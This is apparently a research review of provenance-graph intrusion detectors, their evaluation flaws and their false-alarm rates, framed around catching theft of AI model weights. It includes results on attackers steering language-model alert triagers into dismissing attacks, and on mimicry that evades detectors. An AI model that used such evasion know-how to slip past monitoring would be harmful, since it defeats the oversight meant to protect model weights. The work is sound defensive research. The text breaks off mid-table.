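The recordings also make detection easier than it would be in practice. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) assessed how synthetic the harmless activity was by looking for small graph patterns that recurred at predictable intervals, as a script's actions would. They assessed how much the attacks stood out by measuring how much of each attack resembled something in the harmless training data.

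They then tested Kairos, Flash, R-CAID and a plain graph neural network on the DARPA recordings and two smaller datasets. For all four, synthetic background activity greatly inflated the share of harmless items that the detector correctly left alone, and conspicuous attacks inflated the share of malicious items it caught. A detector can easily recognize a script as harmless when the script repeats what it did in the training data, and can easily flag an attacker who does things no program on the host has done before.

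An AI cluster's jobs are probably regular enough for a low false-alarm rate to carry over reasonably well, as long as the work stays the same. But a thief who copied weights with the usual tools would be far less conspicuous than DARPA's attackers. The published figures are therefore probably a worse guide to the number of missed thefts than to the number of false alarms.

### How many nodes are malicious

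Researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct alarm. DARPA described its attacks in prose, so each research group had to decide which nodes in the graph were part of an attack. Jiang and colleagues identify three common shortcuts. The evaluations of ThreaTrace, Flash and Magic label everything within two steps of an attack node as malicious. The Kairos evaluation labels everything in a batch of events that contains part of an attack as malicious, and the R-CAID evaluation labels everything descended from the attack's starting point.

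The Orthrus paper instead manually compares DARPA's documentation with the data and labels only the nodes directly involved. The table shows how many nodes each approach labels as malicious.

| Dataset | Within two steps | Same batch | All descendants | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Engagement 3 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 | 68 |
| THEIA, Engagement 3 | 25,362 | 51,098 | 35,794 | 118 |
| ClearScope, Engagement 3 | 32,451 | 8,727 | 2,750 | 41 |
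| CADETS, Engagement 5 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 | 123 |
| THEIA, Engagement 5 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 | 69 |
| ClearScope, Engagement 5 | 48,488 | 8,636 | 1,020 | 51 |

Between one node in 2,700 and one in 25,000 is malicious by the hand count. High precision is very hard to achieve at those rates, but much easier if thousands of neighbouring nodes are also counted as malicious.

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) show how large the effect can be. They ran ThreaTrace's own code on CADETS. It raised 994 alarms, and they scored those same alarms in four ways.

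| Labels | Only exact matches count | Neighbours also count |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's list | 7 of 994, or 0.7% | 93.8% |
| Orthrus's list | 9 of 994, or 0.9% | 3.7% |

The scoring rule behind the 93.8% figure counts every labelled node near an alarm as a detection, which gives ThreaTrace 12,847 detections, and ignores false alarms near a labelled node, which leaves 843 false alarms. The figure is 12,847 divided by the sum of the two, not a share of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms. By ThreaTrace's own list, only seven of those alarms were on a malicious node.

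An alarm near an attack can help an analyst find the attack, but counting that alarm as a detection would be far too generous for weight theft. Every other program that read the checkpoint is only two steps from the thief's copying program in the graph, so an alarm about an innocent evaluation job would count as catching the thief.

The choice of labels matters even when neighbours earn no credit. Magic's alarms on CADETS have a precision of 0.944 under ThreaTrace's labels and less than 0.001 under Orthrus's. Moon and colleagues do not say which labels are right, and Orthrus's, which were made by hand, could also contain errors. Still, a near-perfect precision figure means little unless the paper states which labels and scoring rule it used.

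### One correct alarm per attack

Bilot and colleagues tested the eight detectors in PIDSMaker on the same prepared data, with the hand-made labels. They list nine shortcomings in earlier work. Bilot and Pasquier think that more thorough experiments or small design changes could fix six:

- alarms that cover too much of the graph
- no measure of whether a detector caught each separate attack
- thresholds that researchers set by hand
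- rival detectors that researchers left untuned
- unreported variation between training runs
- text models that had already seen the test data

The other three lie deeper in the designs, which are needlessly complex, scale poorly and cannot work in real time.

They introduced attack detection precision (ADP) to fill the second gap. A detector scores higher on ADP when it finds at least one node of every attack while raising few false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a recording contains two attacks, A and B, and an analyst checks nodes in order of their anomaly scores.

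| Node checked | Precision so far | Attacks found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, part of attack A | 100% | 1 of 2 |
| 2nd, harmless | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| 3rd, harmless | 33% | 1 of 2 |
| 4th, part of attack B | 50% | 2 of 2 |

ADP is the area under a curve that plots the largest share of attacks the detector can find at each level of precision. Here the detector can find both attacks at a precision of 50% or less, but only one at any higher precision. Drawn in steps, the curve has an area of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. A perfect detector would score 1.

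The score would still be 0.75 if each attack had fifty more nodes that the detector ranked below thousands of harmless ones. The score is reasonable for judging a first warning, since one good alarm can start an investigation, but it is a poor measure of how much of the attack an analyst could then reconstruct.

ADP can also understate how useful a detector is. If a recording contained a single theft, and only one of its nodes stood out, ranking 20th, the ADP would be 1/20 (0.05). A company guarding weights worth many millions of dollars might still gladly check 19 harmless nodes to find the thief. In other cases, ADP makes a detector look more useful than it is. One copy of Orthrus that Moon and colleagues trained had an ADP of 0.501, which sounds moderately good, but an analyst would have had to check 6,754 nodes to reach the last attack.

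Bilot and Pasquier report near-perfect ADP for only two detectors, Orthrus and Velox, on the Engagement 3 version of CADETS. Later work has cast doubt on those scores and, to a lesser extent, on the finding that a network as small as Velox can match Orthrus.

### Picking the best version after the test

Moon and colleagues found that the released code for Orthrus and Velox selects among the model versions saved during training based on their results on the test attacks. ThreaTrace also uses test labels to accept its models, and Magic uses them to set its threshold. Magic's training data include events recorded after the test period. Flash, NodLink and CAPTAIN do not use attack labels in this way.

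To measure the effect of choosing a version by its test score, researchers trained 40 copies each of Orthrus and Velox on two datasets and saved seven versions of every copy. They compared the version with the best test score to the last one saved, which can be chosen without labels.

| Detector and dataset | Average ADP, best version on the test | Average ADP, last version | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
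| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The gain could arise because the detectors train for too long and an earlier version is generally better. Moon and colleagues checked this by choosing each copy's version according to what worked best for the other 39 copies. That gave nearly the same scores as taking the last version, so most of the gain came from picking whichever version of each copy happened to do well on the test.

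These four cases show larger effects than usual. Across 30 combinations of detector, settings and dataset, the median decrease was only 0.032, probably in part because many of the scores were already close to zero. The ranking of the two detectors also stayed the same, with Orthrus ahead on CADETS and Velox ahead on THEIA. So the published comparisons between them may be more reliable than the scores.

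The number of nodes to check is easier for an analyst to interpret than ADP. Using the last saved version, Moon and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked nodes someone would have to check to find at least one from every attack.

| Detector | CADETS | ClearScope | THEIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | 1,228 | 15 | 15,377 |
| Velox | 1,174 | 47 | 443 |
| Kairos | 8,804 | 46 | 1,600 |
| NodLink | 2,331 | 2,519 | 149,215 |

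An analyst working down Orthrus's ranking would reach every attack within 15 nodes on one host and within about 15,000 on another. These figures are averages over repeated training runs, and a few bad runs can raise them a lot. The ranking also covers the whole test period, so an analyst could produce it only after that period ended. It is impossible to say which of the two hosts an AI cluster would resemble.

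### What Velox was reading

The success of Velox suggested that a detector could ignore the graph and rely on the names of programs and files. Moon and colleagues then found a mistake in its code. When the program assembled a node's features for a batch of events, it reused a buffer without clearing it. If a node's features were *x* and the node both sent and received data in the batch, the network got

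(1 + 1/*d*)*x*

instead of *x*, where *d* is the number of events in which the node was on the receiving end. A node that received data once had its features doubled, while the features of one that received data 100 times grew by only 1%. The network could therefore partly infer how busy each node was, which it was not supposed to know.

The clearest test of this mistake removed all names and described each node only as a process, a file or a connection. With the faulty code, Velox still had an average ADP of 0.22 on CADETS and 0.65 on THEIA. Correcting the fault reduced both to about 0.001, so almost all of the detection had come from the accidental input.

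The result with names is less clear. Correcting the code lowered average ADP by 0.38 on CADETS but made no clear difference on THEIA. With another way of turning paths into numbers, the corrected Velox had an ADP of 1.00 on CADETS. Bilot and colleagues' broader claim, that a small network can compete with heavy graph networks, therefore still holds. But these results don't show that names alone are enough, because even the corrected Velox scores a node by its worst-predicted event, which depends on what the node connects to.

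This matters for weight theft because a thief may use only familiar names. If detection on the DARPA recordings depended partly on how active a node was, a detector might notice a program that copies far more than usual. But this accidental signal counted events within a batch, and nobody has shown that it would reveal a large transfer on a host where large transfers are normal.

### A list of familiar names

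Guerra and colleagues tested the value of names more directly, without a neural network. They listed every program name and path in the training data and flagged any process not on the list. They compared this method with Orthrus, Velox, Magic and their own detector, Theseus, on four datasets from Engagement 3. They used labels only for processes and removed known recording errors. No detector's version or threshold could be chosen using data from the test period.

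The table compares them by F1, a common measure that combines precision *P* with the true-positive rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the malicious processes and raises few false alarms. The second column shows how many of the names, paths, command lines and addresses that should have been in the data were there.

| Dataset | Details present | F1, list of names | F1, best learned detector |
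|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) |
| TRACE | 53% | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| THEIA | 87% | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The list did best on all four, but its scores were poor, and only about three in 1,000 of its alarms on FiveDirections were correct. Learned detectors did better on some other measures. On CADETS, 88% of Velox's alarms were correct, compared with 43% of the list's, and Velox's ADP was 0.87. Velox found well under 1% of the malicious processes, so it could have warned an analyst of an attack but would have shown them very little of it.

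AUC can be misleading when attacks are rare. In the same tests, Magic had an AUC of 0.997 on TRACE but flagged none of the malicious processes.

Theseus's results on THEIA were the exception to the learned detectors' weak performance. Theseus combines the text attached to each node with information about the node's neighbours and about other activity in the same 15 minutes. Its average precision, which measures how well a detector places malicious processes near the top of its ranking, was 0.55 on THEIA, while the next best learned detector scored 0.09. About 60% of Theseus's alarms were correct, compared with 18% for the list of names. When Guerra and colleagues lowered its threshold to 0.6 times the original value, its F1 rose to 0.62, more than twice the list's score.

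Theseus's designers suggest that it did better on THEIA because that dataset has more complete and varied details, although the four datasets also differ in their attacks and workloads. The result also calls for caution because they were testing their own system, its results varied widely between training runs, and they chose its version using labelled attacks from an earlier period. The lower threshold worked well on this test, but a company would not have known in advance to use it.

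THEIA is encouraging for an AI company because the company controls its own logging and could record full paths, command lines and addresses on the hosts that store weights. These richer records might let a detector learn relationships that a list of names cannot include, such as which account normally runs which program. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can evade such a list by misusing familiar programs.

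Their results are less encouraging about measuring volume. When they gave Theseus explicit counts of each node's events and connections, its average precision improved on the three poorer datasets but fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on THEIA. They think the counts drew weight away from the better evidence in the text. Counts might be more useful for detecting weight theft, where volume would be part of the evidence, but adding them could still make a detector less accurate in some settings.

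### Two new attacks

If the DARPA recordings are old and unrealistic, newer data should give a better picture. In February 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues presented two datasets in *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* at PRISM, a workshop of the NDSS security conference. Both are recordings of a Windows system, with the same harmless activity and a different automated attack in each. Volunteers browsed the web, edited documents and played games, and an AI agent that can operate a computer did similar routine tasks. Cai and colleagues labelled only the nodes that took part directly in the attack, 20 in the first dataset and 44 in the second.

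They ran the eight detectors in PIDSMaker with default settings.

| Detector | First attack: found of 20 | First attack: false alarms | Second attack: found of 44 | Second attack: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 20 | 88,235 | 44 | 13,202 |
| Magic | 20 | 24,843 | 42 | 2,074 |
| Flash | 11 | 55,080 | 15 | 5,632 |
| NodLink | 1 | 9,219 | 13 | 1,306 |
| Orthrus | 0 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Kairos, R-CAID and Velox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

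The only result an analyst could use came from Orthrus on the second attack, where four of its 11 alarms were correct. The other detectors either raised more than a thousand false alarms or raised no alarms at all. Velox raised none, despite doing very well on the DARPA data.

ThreaTrace's perfect detection is probably an error. Cai and colleagues used the PIDSMaker framework, and Moon and colleagues found that PIDSMaker's version of ThreaTrace reverses a decision in the original code. In all 15 of Moon and colleagues' runs, that version flagged every node it scored, so it could not miss an attack among those nodes.

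The other results are weak evidence against the detectors, because each dataset contains one short attack and nobody tuned the settings. Cai and colleagues also say that the training data may not have covered enough normal behaviour, which would explain many of the false alarms. But a company that installed one of these detectors without much tuning could face similar problems.

### Testing for weight theft

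A fair test would need a cluster where jobs train, evaluate and serve models, with all the checkpoint traffic they create. Guerra and colleagues want future datasets to include documented changes in harmless activity. On a cluster, these might include a model release, a failed training run and a move to new storage. Without such changes, a detector could look accurate merely because nothing changed between its training and testing.

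Some of the thefts should use unfamiliar programs and others approved ones. It would also help to match each theft with a legitimate transfer in which the same program sends the same files to an authorised destination. A detector that flagged both would only have learned to recognise large transfers.

Labels would have to apply to individual events. Guerra and colleagues point out that a compromised process may continue its harmless work, and a label on the whole process doesn't separate that work from the malicious activity. If someone stole weights through the approved copying program, its process might have made thousands of proper transfers and one improper one. If the whole process were labeled malicious, an alarm about any of those transfers would count as correct.

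Developers would have to fix their settings before seeing the test, train each detector several times and report every result, as Moon and colleagues recommend. They could tune the detectors on a separate set of staged thefts. The test should also include simple baselines. Besides a list of names, the obvious ones are a list of authorised destinations and a limit on how much each program may send. A complicated detector would have to beat both to be worth using.

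Timing should count as well. Cai and colleagues propose a measure that gives less credit to later detections, but they have not yet applied it. In its simplest form, an alarm raised a quarter of the way through an attack earns three quarters of the credit of one raised at the start. For weight theft, it would be better to measure an attack's progress by the share of the weights already stolen than by elapsed time, because an intruder may spend weeks exploring before a transfer that lasts 40 minutes.

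Such a test could use checkpoints filled with random numbers, which would produce almost the same graph as real ones because provenance logs leave out the contents of files. The staff running the test could copy the fake checkpoints to an outside server without putting a real model at risk.

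## False alarms on working cloud hosts

Computers in everyday use are a harder test than DARPA's recordings. With data from the two commercial services described earlier, one for Linux cloud servers and one for Windows computers, Xiao and colleagues asked four questions about Magic, Flash, Orthrus, Kairos and NodLink:

- Does a detector trained on one machine work on another?
- Does it catch real attacks?
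- How many false alarms does it raise when ordinary work keeps changing?
- How long does it take to run?

Each detector ran with its published settings, and its results were averaged over ten runs. Although the services have thousands of users, the tests used only a handful of their machines, plus two sandboxes (isolated machines for running attacks safely).

Ordinary work on a real host was much less predictable than in DARPA's Engagement 3 recordings. For more than 96% of processes in the recordings, less than a fifth of the log entries were unfamiliar compared with earlier logs. On the real host, that was true of only about 65% of processes, and for about 20% every entry was unfamiliar.

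### From one machine to another

In each sandbox, Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on system startup activity, then installed a backdoor. They also swapped the training data between machines. The table shows the resulting AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Cloud sandbox, own data | Windows sandbox, own data | Windows sandbox, data from another Windows host | Windows sandbox, cloud data | Cloud sandbox, Windows data |
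|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Flash | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Orthrus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Kairos | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| NodLink | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

On the cloud sandbox, the detectors on average did no better than guessing, and Orthrus and Kairos usually scored the attack as more normal than harmless activity. NodLink ranked nodes well, but its default threshold was so high that it flagged only 1.8% of malicious nodes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned little from the cloud data because it consisted mostly of processes starting and stopping.

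The reported average loss on the Windows sandbox was 27 percentage points on a different host (from 0.87 to 0.60) and 38 percentage points on a different platform (from 0.87 to 0.49). However, detectors trained on Windows data did better on the cloud sandbox than those trained on data from that sandbox, probably because the Windows data was more varied.

An AI company would want to train one detector and install it on hundreds of hosts. Hosts that run the same training software should resemble each other more than a customer's computer resembles a sandbox, so a detector may lose less performance when it moves between them. But it would be risky to assume that a detector trained on inference servers would work on storage hosts.

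### A mining attack on a cloud server

Xiao and colleagues also tested the detectors on an attack that had affected more than 2,000 cloud hosts. The attackers got in through a weak database password and installed disguised cryptocurrency-mining software. The researchers picked one compromised host at random, trained the detectors on its data from the four days before the attack, and tested them on the first day of the attack.

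| Detector | Malicious nodes caught | Harmless nodes flagged | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 39% | 51% | 116,374 | 0.39 |
| Flash | 0.35% | 4.3% | 9,668 | 0.54 |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | 0.004% | 9 | 0.64 |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 52% | 28,302 | 0.56 |
| NodLink | 86% | 18.5% | 39,830 | 0.92 |

The row for Kairos is hard to compare with the others, because it counts about 210,000 malicious items instead of about 32,000.

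NodLink was the only detector to catch most of the attack, but it also raised almost 40,000 false alarms from one host in one day. The number is less overwhelming if an analyst groups repeated runs of the same program. The false alarms came from 321 distinct entities and the correct ones from 112, so about a quarter of the 433 entities were malicious.

Orthrus would have given an analyst far less to read. It averaged nine correct alarms and nine false ones, which is enough to start an investigation. However, a separate breakdown by entity shows no correct alarms and six false ones, so a company could not rely on Orthrus for that warning.

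Xiao and colleagues attribute NodLink's success to the attackers' command lines, which looked unlike anything else on the host. Across several datasets, they also found a correlation of about 0.73 between Magic's AUC and how much malicious nodes differed from harmless ones in the features Magic uses. The average AUC was 0.61 for the mining attack and 0.57 for a second real case, in which an information thief was already on the machine during training.

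Running time was a smaller problem and grew in proportion to graph size. Flash, the fastest detector, checked a graph of more than 600,000 nodes and edges in about four seconds on one GPU, not counting the time needed to prepare the data and build the graph.

### Rare, new and renamed activity

Xiao and colleagues studied false alarms in the absence of an attack, using a Windows computer on which unfamiliar processes appeared every day. They trained the five detectors on one day of activity and tested them on the following week. Orthrus flagged less than 1% of harmless nodes and Kairos less than 12%, while the other three flagged more than 23%.

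The false alarms had three causes:

- **Rare activity** had appeared in training, but seldom. It caused about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash. One system process, for example, ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information.
- **New activity** had never appeared in training, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting.
- **Renamed activity** was familiar work with new file names, command lines or addresses. It was the main cause of NodLink's false alarms.

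The researchers then tried to remove false alarms after detection by grouping similar processes. They described each process by the files, programs and connections it used, giving each one the weight

*f* × log(*N* / *n*),

where *f* is how often the process used it, *N* is the number of processes and *n* is the number that used it. Something that every process uses gets a weight of zero. A clustering algorithm then put similar processes together, and the method dismissed every group of more than 20 as harmless.

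This cut NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were also a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst could check one process from each group and skip the rest. The measurement comes from a Windows computer, not a cloud host.

Dismissing large groups is riskier than merging them. The mining software ran so often that each malicious entity produced about 244 flagged nodes, and a rule that treats repetition as harmless might have dismissed them. Stealing weights could also involve repeated actions, since a checkpoint may consist of hundreds of files. Xiao and colleagues leave to future research the problem of removing false alarms without also discarding attacks.

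### How many false alarms to expect

Orthrus and Velox set their thresholds at the highest score in harmless validation data. Moon and colleagues point out that the size of the validation set then determines the false-alarm rate. Suppose the set has 100,000 nodes and a new harmless node behaves just like them. With no tied scores, the new node is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100,001, so it has a 1 in 100,001 chance of coming top and setting off an alarm. In general,

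expected false alarms = *N*ₜₑₛₜ / (*N*ᵥₐₗ + 1),

where *N*ₜₑₛₜ is the number of harmless nodes in the test period and *N*ᵥₐₗ the number in the validation set. A cluster that produces 10 million harmless nodes a day would get about 100 false alarms a day from this threshold, however good the model was.

A threshold set on *D* clean days of the whole cluster's activity should give about 1/*D* false alarms a day, so ten days of validation data would mean about one every ten days. If each of 1,000 hosts instead had its own threshold, set on its own ten days, the cluster would get about 100 a day. A shared threshold is therefore much better, provided the hosts behave alike. A longer validation period gives fewer false alarms but raises the threshold, so the detector will miss more attacks.

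When Moon and colleagues reduced the validation data for one model on the CADETS recording, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same. The formula also fails when new activity differs from the validation data. On ClearScope, most of another model's false alarms came from network connections that had not appeared in training.

Precision also depends on how rare attacks are. If a share *π* of nodes is malicious, and a detector has a true-positive rate *R* and a false-positive rate *F*, then

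precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

The next table applies this formula to NodLink's rates from the mining attack, 86% and 18.5%. The middle row uses the upper limit that *Are we there yet?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives for the share of attack-related data in practice.

| Share of nodes that are malicious | Precision | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8%, as on the mining host | 41% | 1.5 |
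| 0.1% | 0.46% | about 215 |
| 0.001% | 0.005% | about 21,500 |

A quick theft of weights could fall below the last row, because it might involve only a few programs, files and connections among millions of nodes.

### Research clusters and serving clusters

We can only infer how these results apply to AI clusters. All three causes that Xiao and colleagues found should be common on a research cluster, where code and checkpoint names keep changing and some work, such as recovery from a failure, is rare.

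More validation data would not fully solve this. Suppose 0.1% of a cluster's 10 million daily nodes belong to work unlike anything in the validation data, and a tenth of those nodes score above the threshold. That would add 1,000 false alarms a day to the 100 the formula predicts. Many would probably be near-copies, because a new training script may run on hundreds of hosts at once. Merging similar alarms should therefore help more here than it did on a single Windows computer.

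A cluster of inference servers should produce far fewer false alarms, because its servers load the same files and run the same programs until the next release. If one month is much like the next, a shared threshold set on 30 clean days would produce about one false alarm a month. A new release would disrupt this pattern, but the company would know when to expect it.

An unfamiliar copying program would be easier to notice on a quiet host, but the poor results on the cloud sandbox suggest that a detector would not necessarily be better at recognising theft there.

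### What security teams say they would accept

Dong and colleagues interviewed ten security managers and analysed 37 questionnaires from security engineers. The most common answers were that a system should raise fewer than 0.1 alarms per host per day and that the graph explaining an alarm should have fewer than 50 nodes. The head of server security at ByteDance, whose AI platform handles many checkpoints, wanted no more than 0.001 alarms per host per day, which is one a day across 1,000 hosts.

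None of the 20 research papers they reviewed reported alarms per host per day, so they ran three systems on data from more than 300 computers belonging to ten customers of a security company. ProvDetector, the only one of the three not described earlier, looks for unusual paths through the graph.

| System | Alarms per host per day | Average nodes per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unicorn | 0.13 | 17,853 |
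| HOLMES | 12.1 | 81 |
| ProvDetector | 56.3 | 5 |

Unicorn nearly met the target for alarms, but each alarm covered a whole graph. ProvDetector raised hundreds of times too many alarms, although they were easy to read.

The two managers who gave a target for precision wanted at least 85 to 90%. If 0.1% of nodes were malicious, a detector that caught the same share of them as NodLink would need a false-positive rate of about 0.015% to reach 85% precision. That is about 1/1,200 of NodLink's rate on the mining host.

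These answers are from 2023, but more recent work does not suggest the problem has gone away. In 2025, Bilot and colleagues judged the systems they tested "not viable for practical deployment". *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), citing an industrial survey, still lists the effort of interpreting alarms as a main obstacle to adoption.

A company guarding weights could reasonably accept more alarms per host than these managers would, because it might watch only a few hosts and has more to lose. Five alarms a day from each of 20 storage hosts would be 50 times the usual target, but only 100 alarms a day in total. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours, the full working day of four or five analysts.

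A strict limit on alarms can also hide the attack. Moon and colleagues replayed one DARPA recording with a rolling cap of ten alarms. Earlier alarms had filled the queue, so the cap discarded both correct alarms. On another recording, a cap of ten kept an alarm for each of the two attacks, but a cap of five missed both attacks.

### Ranking alarms by their history

Security teams triage alarms, deciding which ones to investigate. In the estimates that *CORTEX* (2025) cites, the share of alarms that are false ranges from 40–45% to nearly 99%. A provenance graph can help with triage even if another product raised the alarm.

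NoDoze (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) starts from an alarm and traces what led to it and what followed. It scores each event by how rare it has been in the organisation, comparing how often a program did something to a particular target with how often it did the same thing to any target. It then combines the scores along the chain of events, so a common event counts for more if it follows a rare one.

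NoDoze ran for five days on 191 computers in everyday use. A commercial detector raised 364 alarms, of which 50 came from staged attacks and 314 were false. With the cutoff set to keep all 50 true alarms, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones. At 20 minutes per alarm, that would save analysts about 90 hours.

By this count, false alarms fell from about 0.33 per host per day to 0.05, within the limit that Dong and colleagues later reported. But Hassan and colleagues set the cutoff using the same labelled alarms they used to measure the reduction. A company would have to choose the cutoff before knowing which alarms were real.

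In one of the staged attacks, an employee stole designs with a script that collected them, compressed them and sent them to an outside server. NoDoze ranked the attack at the top because that chain of events had never happened in the organisation. On an AI cluster, collecting and sending large files is routine, so a theft would have to look rare mostly because of its destination. An unfamiliar destination affects NoDoze's score, which gives NoDoze an advantage over detectors that predict only the type of event.

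However, NoDoze can rank only the alarms it receives, so it cannot help with a theft that no detector flagged. Provenance triage can also take over a minute per alarm, according to *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024). At one minute each, a single computer would need about four weeks to triage NodLink's false alarms from one day of the mining attack.

### Language models as the first reader

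Language models can read and explain command lines, so several research groups have tried using them for triage. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested them in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation is unusually relevant because its 26 types of attack include the theft of model weights, for example by a personal job that loads a production checkpoint. However, the study combines logs from 35 sources and does not test a provenance detector on an AI cluster.

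In one experiment, two Gemini models each removed about 90% of false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about three. But they also dismissed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. An attacker who could keep adjusting the text that the smaller model read got it to dismiss, within eight attempts, 56% of the attacks that it would otherwise have kept.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an investigation in which models use tools to search the logs themselves. Across 1,247 alarms, each missed at least 40% of the attack-related ones. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of these alarms when their searches found no records. This would be dangerous on a host whose collector drops events, because the model could treat a gap in the log as evidence that no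 attack happened.

Their own design has one agent argue against the proposed decision and another judge the dispute. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack-related alarms and sent 18.4% of all alarms to analysts.

That result may not carry over to weight theft. Two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alarms, so passing on only the alarms from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack-related alarms with no false ones. A theft of model weights, however, could set off the same rule as a backup.

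Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent the highest-risk alarms straight to analysts, and the model could close other alarms only if it was highly confident. With Gemini 4, this system caught 61% of all attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model had the final decision on 25 detected attacks and dismissed none of them, although it dismissed four in three new simulations. The system caught only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had left out when tuning the rules.

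When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks that one system without a language model detected with at most ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. The limit was analysts' time, since computing costs per event hardly changed. On a DARPA provenance recording, Canale's methods detected all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day.

A company could apply the same policy to weights by sending every alarm that involves a checkpoint to a person and letting a model close only the rest. Analysts might be able to read all the checkpoint alarms from a serving cluster, but a research cluster, where many jobs read checkpoints, could produce enough to overwhelm them again.

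## Attackers who behave like ordinary processes

A thief whose actions look like ordinary work may never set off an alarm. If a theft and a backup left identical records, no detector could tell them apart. When the records are similar but not identical, a standard result in statistics limits how well any detector can do.

### A limit on every detector

Suppose that a theft is a single transfer, and that each transfer leaves one of several possible records in the log. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that a theft leaves record *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the chance that an ordinary transfer does. The total variation distance between the two is

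*D* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible records. *D* is 0 if every record is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no record can come from both.

A detector in effect chooses which records to flag. Its true-positive rate is the total of *P* over those records and its false-positive rate is the total of *Q*. The two totals can never differ by more than *D*, so

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ *D*.

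In this invented example, the log records only the size of each transfer.

| Size | Ordinary transfers | Thefts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Medium | 30% | 32% | +2 points |
| Large | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

The absolute differences add up to 10 percentage points, and *D* is half that, or 0.05. A detector that flagged medium and large transfers would catch 45% of thefts and flag 40% of ordinary transfers, a gap of five points. No other rule gives a larger gap.

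No company could work with a false-positive rate of 40%. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector could catch at most 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of thefts. It would get close to that limit only if about 5% of thefts left a record that ordinary work never leaves. In the example, ordinary work produces all three transfer sizes, and the best a detector could do at the 0.1% rate is flag one large transfer in a hundred at random, which would catch 0.13% of thefts.

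The distance depends on the log as well as the thief. If the log left out sizes, the three rows would become one and *D* would fall to zero. Merging nodes or deleting events can also reduce the distance, and no later analysis can restore it. A company can increase the distance by recording more detail or by making its ordinary work more uniform.

### When evidence adds up

A long theft can be much easier to detect than any one step of it. A checkpoint may consist of hundreds or thousands of files. If a theft takes 1,000 independent transfers, with sizes distributed as in the table, about 130 would be large, compared with about 100 in an ordinary batch of 1,000.

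An alarm set at 131 large transfers would go off for about 0.1% of ordinary batches and nearly half of thefts. With 2,000 transfers and the alarm set at 243, it would catch about 88% of thefts at the same false-positive rate. The distance between two batches of *n* independent events is at most *n* times the distance for one event, so near-certain detection would require at least 20 such transfers.

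Real transfers are not independent, though. If a thief copies a complete checkpoint that was also backed up last night, the files have the same sizes as in the backup, so even a thousand file sizes provide no evidence of theft. The destination or the day's total transfer volume might still reveal it.

The detector also has to add up the evidence. Orthrus does not, because it keeps only a node's highest loss. Kairos and Unicorn can combine evidence over time, which should help them detect a long theft if each step is at least a little unusual.

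### Mimicry since 2002

Mimicry is the deliberate imitation of ordinary activity. Wagner and Soto introduced the idea in 2002, when they showed that attackers could evade an early detector that judged programs by short sequences of system calls. Others extended the result to related detectors, casting doubt on that whole generation of anomaly detection. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues found that mimicry could also evade the provenance detectors of that time.

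Attackers could also evade many publicly shared, fixed detection rules, according to an analysis cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of temporal reasoning in host detectors. The survey concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detection was robust by construction in the settings researchers had tested.

The survey also distinguishes mimicry from tampering with records. The log can remain completely accurate during mimicry, so protecting it against changes doesn't make an imitator easier to recognise, though it may be useful for other reasons.

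### An information thief who was there first

Xiao and colleagues tested their five detectors on a real theft from a Windows computer. The intruder had arrived before anyone installed a provenance detector. Like many harmless programs, the program used in the theft loaded code libraries and opened connections, which it used to send sensitive information to malicious websites. The researchers trained the detectors on four days of logs, which included the thief's activity, and tested them on one day of logs. They then repeated the test after training the detectors on data from a clean sandbox.

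| Detector | Malicious items caught | False alarms | AUC | AUC with sandbox training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
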